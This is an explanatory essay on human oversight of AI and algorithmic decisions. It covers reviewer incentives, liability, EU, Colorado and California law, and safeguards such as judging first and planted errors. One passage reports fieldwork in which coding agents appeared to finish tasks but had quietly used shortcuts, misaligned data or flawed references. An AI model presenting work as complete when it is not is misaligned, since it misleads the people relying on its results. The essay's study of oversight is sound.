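Managers can also put pressure on reviewers by counting their overrides. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed workers who used the Allegheny County screening tool. Workers described organizational pressure to agree with the score, and some worried about how managers would see them if they disagreed too often. They still overrode it, and research on Allegheny's errors and racial disparities suggests that many of those overrides were useful. Reviewers can therefore exercise real oversight under this kind of pressure, although an interview study cannot show how many more errors they would have caught without it.

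Managers have good reason to look at overrides, since some reviewers override the tool out of prejudice or overconfidence. But managers cannot tell from a count which overrides were right. A reviewer who knows only that someone is counting her overrides can protect herself by overriding the tool only in the clearest cases and approving its advice in the rest.

Two crew members at a restaurant chain told Lee and colleagues that someone came in to check whether they were following the scheduling system. One said staff complied for a while after a visit and then went back to doing as they liked. The visits probably didn't change their opinion of the system.

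### Liability for overriding the tool

Reviewers in some professions also have to consider what a court would make of an override. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked about 1,300 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was now suing. In some versions an AI tool had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed with it. In others the AI had missed it too, or the radiologist had not used AI. The percentages show how many participants sided with the patient:

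| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the problem, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| Radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |

The radiologist looked worse after disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right than after working without AI. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection, as the small differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant. In the brain bleed case, participants were easier on the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

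These results suggest that the legal risk of disagreeing depends on what the AI recommends. If it flags a scan, dismissing the flag risks a lawsuit over a missed disease, while accepting a false flag usually leads only to another test, so the radiologist has a strong reason to agree. If the AI reports nothing, agreeing risks missing a disease. Fear of liability should therefore lead to more unnecessary follow-up tests, not more approvals of every output. The participants judged short written cases without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating, so the percentages are not forecasts of real verdicts.

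A recommendation may protect a decision-maker better when it comes from the government. Before Kentucky's 2011 bail law took effect, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level, which court staff calculated with a simple points checklist. The law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how staff calculated the scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

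Among cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent. This estimate accounts for judges having used the risk levels in only about 80 percent of cases before the law required them to. Judges could easily override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" over the phone. In terms of the caseworker example, *J* was close to zero, so paperwork can hardly explain the change.

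Albright argues that a recommendation to release a defendant reduced the criticism a judge risked if that person then committed a crime. The public can see that error, but nobody can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well, so judges who fear criticism have a reason to be harsh. With a recommendation to release, they could say they had followed the state's advice. Departing from a risk assessment can expose an official to blame. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the assessment.

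The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may also have changed their decisions because the legislature had made its wishes clear, whether or not they felt protected. Stevenson also found that they drifted back toward their earlier habits. If Albright is right, though, protecting reviewers from blame is not always bad for the people they judge. In Kentucky it reduced judges' fear of being blamed for a release, a pressure unrelated to the defendant in front of them.

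### Blame without control

A reviewer who agrees with the tool can still be blamed if the tool is wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because the blame they take protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

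One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which did not involve AI. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practice. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion was about those errors. Elish argues that blaming the pilots drew attention away from the design and training that had put them in that position, but does not claim that they were blameless.

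Blame for approving a wrong recommendation raises *W*, which should make a reviewer more willing to override. If the caseworker faced ten hours' trouble for either mistake, she would override once she was 52.5 percent sure that the tool was wrong. But more blame improves her decisions only if she has the time and information to tell which recommendations are wrong. Suppose she has a few seconds per case and knows only that the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time. Then *p* is 5 percent for every case, so she approves them all and takes the blame for the one in twenty that are wrong.

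The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position toward their customers, because they had to explain why automated underwriting systems had approved or refused loans. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only tell the second that he did not know why. Two branch managers said the system gave them few ways to add context when a bankruptcy had followed a medical-insurance event or a natural disaster. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the employees answered for decisions that the system had made.

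Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, warn that ordinary users of AI agents could also become "liability sponges" for failures that other people's design choices helped cause. They cite OpenAI's announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because they could interrupt or stop the agent. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

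Passi and Singh base the report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed they had used a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. This is good evidence that specialists can find an agent's mistakes hard to see, but it doesn't show who takes the blame afterward, because the laboratory was testing the agents and expected them to fail.

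Even so, the way agents ask for permission makes the concern plausible. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and after a failure each approval could serve as proof that a person had agreed. The company that built the agent would know far more about its weaknesses than the user who approved the action.

### Who canceled the humanities grants?

In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency, terminated more than 1,400 grants. The termination letters carried the signature of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but court records later showed that he had not chosen which grants to end and that other people had added his signature.

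Those people worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, depositions and government documents showed that two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had directed McDonald in the cuts. They testified that they were looking for grants they thought promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and others they believed added to the national debt. DOGE used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted DEI, without explaining what DOGE meant by the term. The canceled grants included educational programming about the Holocaust and a book about HIV in prisons.

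Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for them without a trial (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She held that the grant terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE officials "lacked statutory authority to identify, select, or direct" the terminations, according to the order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies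 v. McDonald* lists the case as ongoing.

| Question | What the court record showed |
|---|---|
| Who labeled grants as DEI? | DOGE staff, using ChatGPT |
| Who directed the terminations? | Fox and Cavanaugh of DOGE |
| Whose signature was on the letters? | McDonald's, placed there by DOGE |
| Did DOGE have the authority? | No, the court held |

McDonald was the agency's general counsel as well as its acting chairman, so he was better placed than most reviewers to question whether the process was lawful. The ruling does not depend on what he thought he would risk by refusing, and the case is weak evidence that fear of a penalty explains his part in it. It is much stronger evidence that a signature may not show who made a decision, so a required sign-off works as a check only if the reviewer personally gives it.

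The government also tried to shift some of the responsibility to the software. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* notes that the judge criticized officials for using AI to identify grants and then blaming it for the recommendations. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because the officials blamed the tool to protect themselves. The excuse failed in court, where the legality of the cuts depended on what the officials had done and whether they had the power to do it. But few recommendations reach a court, and the same excuse may work with a supervisor.

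### When other people can see who relies on AI

Fear of disapproval can also push people to reject good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this with 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork, in a field version of his online experiment with blurred images. Again, participants answered first and could then switch to the AI's recommendation, which was right 85 percent of the time. A human-resources specialist would rate them afterward, and better ratings improved their chances of a second job at double the pay.

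The specialist saw only how many final answers were correct for one group, but for the others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. Workers switched in 26.2 percent of cases when the specialist could see how often they did so, compared with 30.5 percent when the specialist could not. Their accuracy was also lower when their switching was visible, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent.

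The workers did not become better at choosing which advice to accept. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Judging from the figures, they lost about 63 correct answers for every 100 recommendations they turned down because someone would see. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform made no difference.

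Almog explains the result with a threshold much like the caseworker's. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85 percent sure of her own. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, her threshold is lower. A penalty equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy lowers it to 75 percent, so she keeps her own answer when she is between 75 and 85 percent sure, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

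The workers had reason to expect a penalty. Almog later rehired some of them to rate other workers. Their pay depended partly on how accurate a matched partner was, yet they still marked people down for using AI. Three additional switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. When workers could choose a quality for their public feedback to mention, those who expected the feedback to reveal their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment.

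It is less clear whether some groups feel this pressure more. In the earlier online experiment, Almog found that participants from ethnic minorities cut their use of AI substantially, while white participants showed no response. But that analysis was exploratory and covered 220 people, and the larger field experiment found similar effects across demographic groups.

Public attention had the opposite effect on elected judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges became much more likely just before a competitive election to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Elections change judges' incentives as well as how much attention they receive, so the comparison with Almog's workers is not exact.

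The difference may lie in what other people could see. Voters hear about a crime by a defendant whom a judge released, and an opponent can point out that the algorithm advised detention, but voters are unlikely to know how often the judge agrees with it. Almog's evaluators saw how often workers relied on the AI, and the workers expected them to take frequent reliance as a sign of weak judgment. Showing supervisors each reviewer's override rate could therefore increase or reduce agreement with the tool, depending on what the supervisors value. Neither kind of scrutiny clearly improved decisions. Almog's workers became less accurate, and the judges' stricter decisions before elections made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were arrested again.

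## What does the law count as human involvement?

Courts and regulators also have to judge how far a reviewer relied on a tool, usually long after the decision and from whatever records the institution kept. The consequences of their finding depend on the law. Under EU data protection law and California's new rules, a company escapes some restrictions on automated decisions if its reviewers are really involved, so it has a reason to claim that they are. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In Colorado, an employer can exempt its use of a hiring tool from the state's AI law by proving that the tool's output played only a minor part in the decision.

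### Token review in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorizes, or that the person has explicitly consented to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

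In joint guidelines finalized in 2018, European data protection authorities applied Article 22 to some decisions that involve a person, although "solely," read literally, would exempt them all. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and someone who routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. Review has to be more than a "token gesture." The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A company can document authority and competence in advance, but only the reviewers' decisions can show whether they influence results.

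In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted that explanation in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not established how qualified the employees were or given the drivers a personal hearing. In a parallel case, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain its automated decisions, including how it gave drivers fraud scores and earnings profiles.

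The Dutch courts reached opposite results on Uber largely because they expected different amounts of proof from the company. A driver cannot see what happens inside a risk team, so the outcome may depend on who has to supply the evidence.

### When the score is already the decision

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

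The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency, and the lender usually does not know how the agency calculated the score.

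Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying even where the lender's employee has real power to decide. On that reading, a bank does not avoid the judgment by giving its loan officers authority they never use. It also doesn't matter whether they follow the score because of automation bias, fear of a manager or lack of time. But the Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and a careful lender would also follow an accurate score most of the time.

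### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission expects them to make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

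- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the institution that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they cover self-control much less. Neither article requires overseers to want to reduce the risk or to catch a set share of errors.

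The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm. The Act's preamble adds that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, although such a log would not show how carefully each person checked the match.

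These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) also gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on whether a human took part in a decision about someone.

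### Colorado's presumption

In May 2026 Colorado replaced an AI law that had never taken effect with a narrower one, which applies from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. On November 19 the state's attorney general adopted rules on how to establish material influence.

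Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
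- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the subject knowledge to make their own review

Evidence that the decision departed from the output also counts. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

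Under the Colorado rules, the state needs to show only that someone saw the score. The score is then presumed to have made a difference, and an employer without records can't rebut that. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove the difference using records that only the employer has, and would lose if there were none. Under the presumption, an average review time like the disputed 1.2 seconds at Cigna would become evidence about whether reviewers had enough time.

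The presumption settles whether the law covers the tool's use, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law applies, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. The employer must finish that review within 45 days without using AI. Applicants get no new right to sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. Companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney adds that the rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

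The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to an October draft that applied the presumption only if the decision was also consistent with the output. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this condition confused correlation with causation, because it also covered a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations wanted stronger rules.

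Crenshaw is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. Suppose a tool is right 95 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A reviewer who glances at the score and ignores it will still agree with it in 86 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). But this reviewer must have relied on something else, and the employer can show what it was much more easily than the state can. The draft presumption depended on agreement, but the adopted one, as Staney describes it, starts when the reviewer sees the score, so it covers even more independent reviewers.

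A more serious weakness is that the rebuttal evidence may not show independence. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had time, expertise, authority and plenty of data, yet they usually chose the option the agent favored. Most of them could still have produced convincing evidence of a review.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards for when an AI output falls outside the law. Under the first, the output had to be trifling, and an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Under the second, the output only had to be less than a substantial factor, and the evidence concerned the decision-maker's other information, authority and knowledge. According to Crenshaw, the October draft used the second standard. A judgment recorded in advance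 is better evidence because it is harder to fake and shows what the reviewer thought without the tool, although the reviewer may still abandon it later.

Notices to applicants could also mislead them about human review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required notices to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, a landlord tells a tenant that an employee reviews the score used to set security deposits, which would be true even if the employee had never changed a deposit.

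### California and the United Kingdom

California's rules also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they cover less. They apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls a relatively high bar. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in its guide *California's ADMT rules under the CCPA*, interprets this as ruling out approval by ticking a box.

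The hiring manager in Colorado's example would probably meet California's test, so the California rules would not cover the tool. In Colorado, the employer would first have to produce evidence. California's test also does not separately require that the reviewer have enough time. A business covered by the California rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

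The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies therefore have less reason to add a nominal reviewer to avoid a ban, but they still have some reason to add one to avoid the safeguards.

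Colorado's older privacy law has a category, "human-reviewed" processing, that is close to nominal oversight. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish it from solely automated and human-involved processing. Processing counts as human-involved only if someone meaningfully considers the data or output and can change the outcome. If a person looks at the output but doesn't meet both conditions, the processing is only human-reviewed. The rules require a company to assess risky profiling in all three categories, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove that duty.

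### Awareness as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism of the AI Act is that it makes the wrong party responsible for automation bias. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. A provider might also treat the duty as mere notification and only add a warning to the instructions.

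Even a warning that works may make reviewers overcorrect and discount good advice. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a warning raises the share of those errors that reviewers catch by 10 percentage points. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the warning does more harm than good once it also makes reviewers reject an extra 0.53 percent of the correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred such mistakes to a loss of human control. The people whose cases reviewers got wrong would bear part of the harm.

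Awareness is also hard to prove. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, since anyone can make a mistake. Rerunning a workplace's decisions as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

Courts may disagree about which decisions were wrong. In one example, a hiring tool's provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the threshold. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. If the overseer let the result stand, a court would struggle to tell whether this was automation bias or a considered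 judgment.

The Act's wording can be defended. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves argue that providers must therefore check whether their measures work. They also think Article 26 can plausibly be read as requiring deployers to address the causes under their control. They propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

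That would not help with systems that avoid the high-risk category. One exemption covers certain tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, and the Act doesn't define how thorough a proper review must be.

### Oversight as an excuse for bad tools

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He said the policies legitimize flawed tools, because an agency can answer objections to a tool by pointing to the person who reviews its output. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before adopting the algorithm.

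The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto write in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the AI Act presumes that overseers have almost superhuman capacities. They also question the assumption behind much EU technology law that a human makes an automated process more trustworthy. The Digital Services Act, for example, lets online platforms remove content automatically but requires qualified staff to take part in deciding users' complaints. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that review at that stage can undo the harm of a wrongful removal.

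Allegheny's call screeners and the best bail judges improved on their tools, so Green's claim about human ability does not hold everywhere. But lawmakers cannot assume that a given group of reviewers will do as well, which supports his demand for evidence in advance. His claim that oversight legitimizes bad tools is harder to test, because we would need to know which tools agencies would have rejected if they could not promise a human reviewer. Colorado's approach answers part of the criticism, because a promise of review is not enough without evidence. Employers can still adopt a tool first and look for the evidence later.

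The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares some of Green's concerns. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published that September, describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight:

| Subject | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the expected conditions; it will hand unusual cases to a human |
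| How people and technology interact | Automation does not influence human judgment; a decision is not automated if a human supervises; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; operators have adequate means to override; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a system's flaws |
| How people behave | Operators know what to do; they are able to do it; they have fitting intentions |

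The EDPS states that the document does not interpret the law, but several legal tests depend on these assumptions. California's test, for example, relies on the reviewer's authority to change a decision. The EDPS warns that operators who have this authority may still not use it, because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. It recommends that institutions whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations treat the tool as if it decided by itself. This resembles Colorado's presumption, but it is design advice with no legal force.

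### Superiors and silence

None of these rules directly addresses a reviewer who gives in to a superior, or an approval that consists of nobody objecting. Their wording still affects both situations:

| Rule | A superior discourages overrides | Nobody objects before a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Review does not count if the reviewer has no actual influence | Silence alone is not meaningful review |
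| SCHUFA judgment | The reason for relying on the score is irrelevant | Same |
| AI Act, general duties | Relevant only to the reviewer's "authority" and "support" | Allowed if people can intervene effectively |
| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people must verify separately | Not enough, because both must confirm |
| Colorado | Employer needs evidence of authority and independent review | Silence is not evidence of a review |
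| California | Review fails if the reviewer lacks authority to change the decision | Review fails if nobody analyzed the output |

Most of these tests address rank only through the reviewer's authority, which is easy to establish on paper. The EDPS reports that some managers at Polish job centers discouraged or prohibited clerks from changing the computer's profile because they feared scrutiny from higher up. A prohibition removes the clerk's authority, so a court could recognize it if someone proved it existed, but discouragement leaves the formal authority in place. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments, employees were formally responsible for checking debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy. A test based only on whether those employees could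 reject a notice would have missed this problem.

Article 22 also protects people only from decisions by machines, so it doesn't cover bad decisions by humans. If a physician examines a patient and then orders an unnecessary test, a human has made the decision, even if a nurse was too afraid to object. The legal problem arises when the superior has not examined the case either. In the earlier example, a caseworker and a supervisor each took the other's silence as approval. The file would name both people, but neither would have assessed the recommendation. A court that counted reviewers would find human involvement, but a court that followed the Dutch appeal court's approach to Uber would ask what each reviewer had done.

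The AI Act's general duties allow a veto window, because a system with a stop button can continue until someone presses it. The rule on biometric matches, however, forbids action until two people have confirmed the match. If those two people are a police chief and a subordinate who already knows the chief's decision, the second confirmation may add little.

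## Which safeguards make it more likely that errors are caught?

A company can pass most of these legal tests with reviewers who catch very few errors. To protect the people affected, it has to raise the catch rate without making reviewers reject too much good advice. The available safeguards address different causes of deference, and researchers have tested some far more than others:

| Cause of deference | Safeguards | Evidence |
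|---|---|---|
| Pull of the advice | Judging first, training, planted errors | Experiments with AI tools and older automation, with mixed results |
| Rank | Training juniors to speak up and seniors to listen | Studies of flight crews and surgical teams without AI |
| Silence | Explicit approval by a named person | No direct test, but related experiments on shared responsibility |
| Incentives | Equal paperwork, protection for objectors, outside reviewers | Few tests, mostly of accountability in flight simulators |

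### Judging before seeing the output

If the tool's answer acts as an anchor, reviewers could record their own answer before they see the tool's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice.

In an early study, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) gave 199 online participants a nutrition task with a simulated AI adviser. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than participants who simply saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance.

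Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. If judging first has no other effect, it helps reviewers catch more errors only by making them reject more good advice as well.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's advice helps when the AI malfunctions. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten recordings,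 then 60 percent, 50 percent and none in the next three blocks. In the last block, they also paired the sounds with pictures of sound waves from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than the judge-first group had been in its first answers. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly, so participants in that group gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

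Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy in that block is the share of errors that participants caught. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 65 percent and those who judged first caught 52 percent, while guessing would have caught 50 percent. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points for this 13-point gap. This is weak evidence that judging first did harm, but any benefit in that block was probably no more than about 2 points. Across all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well.

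Only six participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 percent figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

The blocks always came in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the AI's decline, the mismatched sounds and the participants' tiredness. Most real malfunctions are less abrupt than a fall to zero, and physicians on a ward would know more about the patient but have less time.

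The trial shows that a reviewer's independent answer helps prevent errors only if the reviewer is willing to keep it, and Locke and Anderson's students often were not. This does not refute the earlier positive results, which came from other tasks and compared different designs.

An institution can still use reviewers' first answers without relying on the reviewers to defend them. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 75 percent of yes-or-no questions, the tool is right on 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 30 percent of cases, and those cases will include 75 percent of the tool's errors. If the software sends every initial disagreement to another person, that person will see the case even if the first reviewer later changes their mind.

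### Training and reminders

Telling people to check the tool is an easier safeguard, but its effect seems to depend on the wording. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research in the 1990s, describes an experiment in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft with an automated monitoring aid. The aid did not use modern AI. Participants knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Six times the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and six times it did not report an event.

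| What the training said | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's directives | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must verify them | 3.31 | 45% |
| You must verify them, and people tend to make these two kinds of error | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the training that described the errors made a significant difference, and it did not help participants notice events that the aid had failed to mention. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive did not affect either kind of error.

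Skitka does not report whether the trained students also ignored more correct directives, so they may have become more suspicious of all directives rather than better at spotting wrong ones. They also flew right after the training, so their results are weak evidence of how reviewers would perform months later. In research on medical software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that the remedies tested until then, including those meant to make people verify, had "produced little success".

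### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that an institution inserts on purpose and withdraws before anyone can act on it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this method. Airport security services use it in daily work, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial.

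Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose that a reviewer who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, also proposes thresholds at which the machine must defer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what reviewers detect and how well they intervene, rather than checking whether the software has an approval button. None of these works offers evidence that planting errors in a tool's output makes reviewers catch more of its real errors.

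It is difficult to choose how many errors to plant. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), participants searched images for a target without an AI tool. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting many errors may therefore keep reviewers more alert, but the measured catch rate will then be higher than the rate without planting.

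An institution that plants few errors will take a long time to learn how many its reviewers catch. If the true catch rate is 60 percent, 25 planted errors give an estimate accurate to within about 19 percentage points, and 100 give one accurate to within about 10. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, 1 percent of them with planted errors, needs 200 working days to see 100 such errors. Pooling a team's results is much faster, but it can hide one person who catches nothing.

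The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the tool makes, because obvious mistakes will make reviewers look better than they are. The institution should check how reviewers handle correct recommendations too, or it will reward people who reject everything. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to rank staff, reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors rather than real ones.

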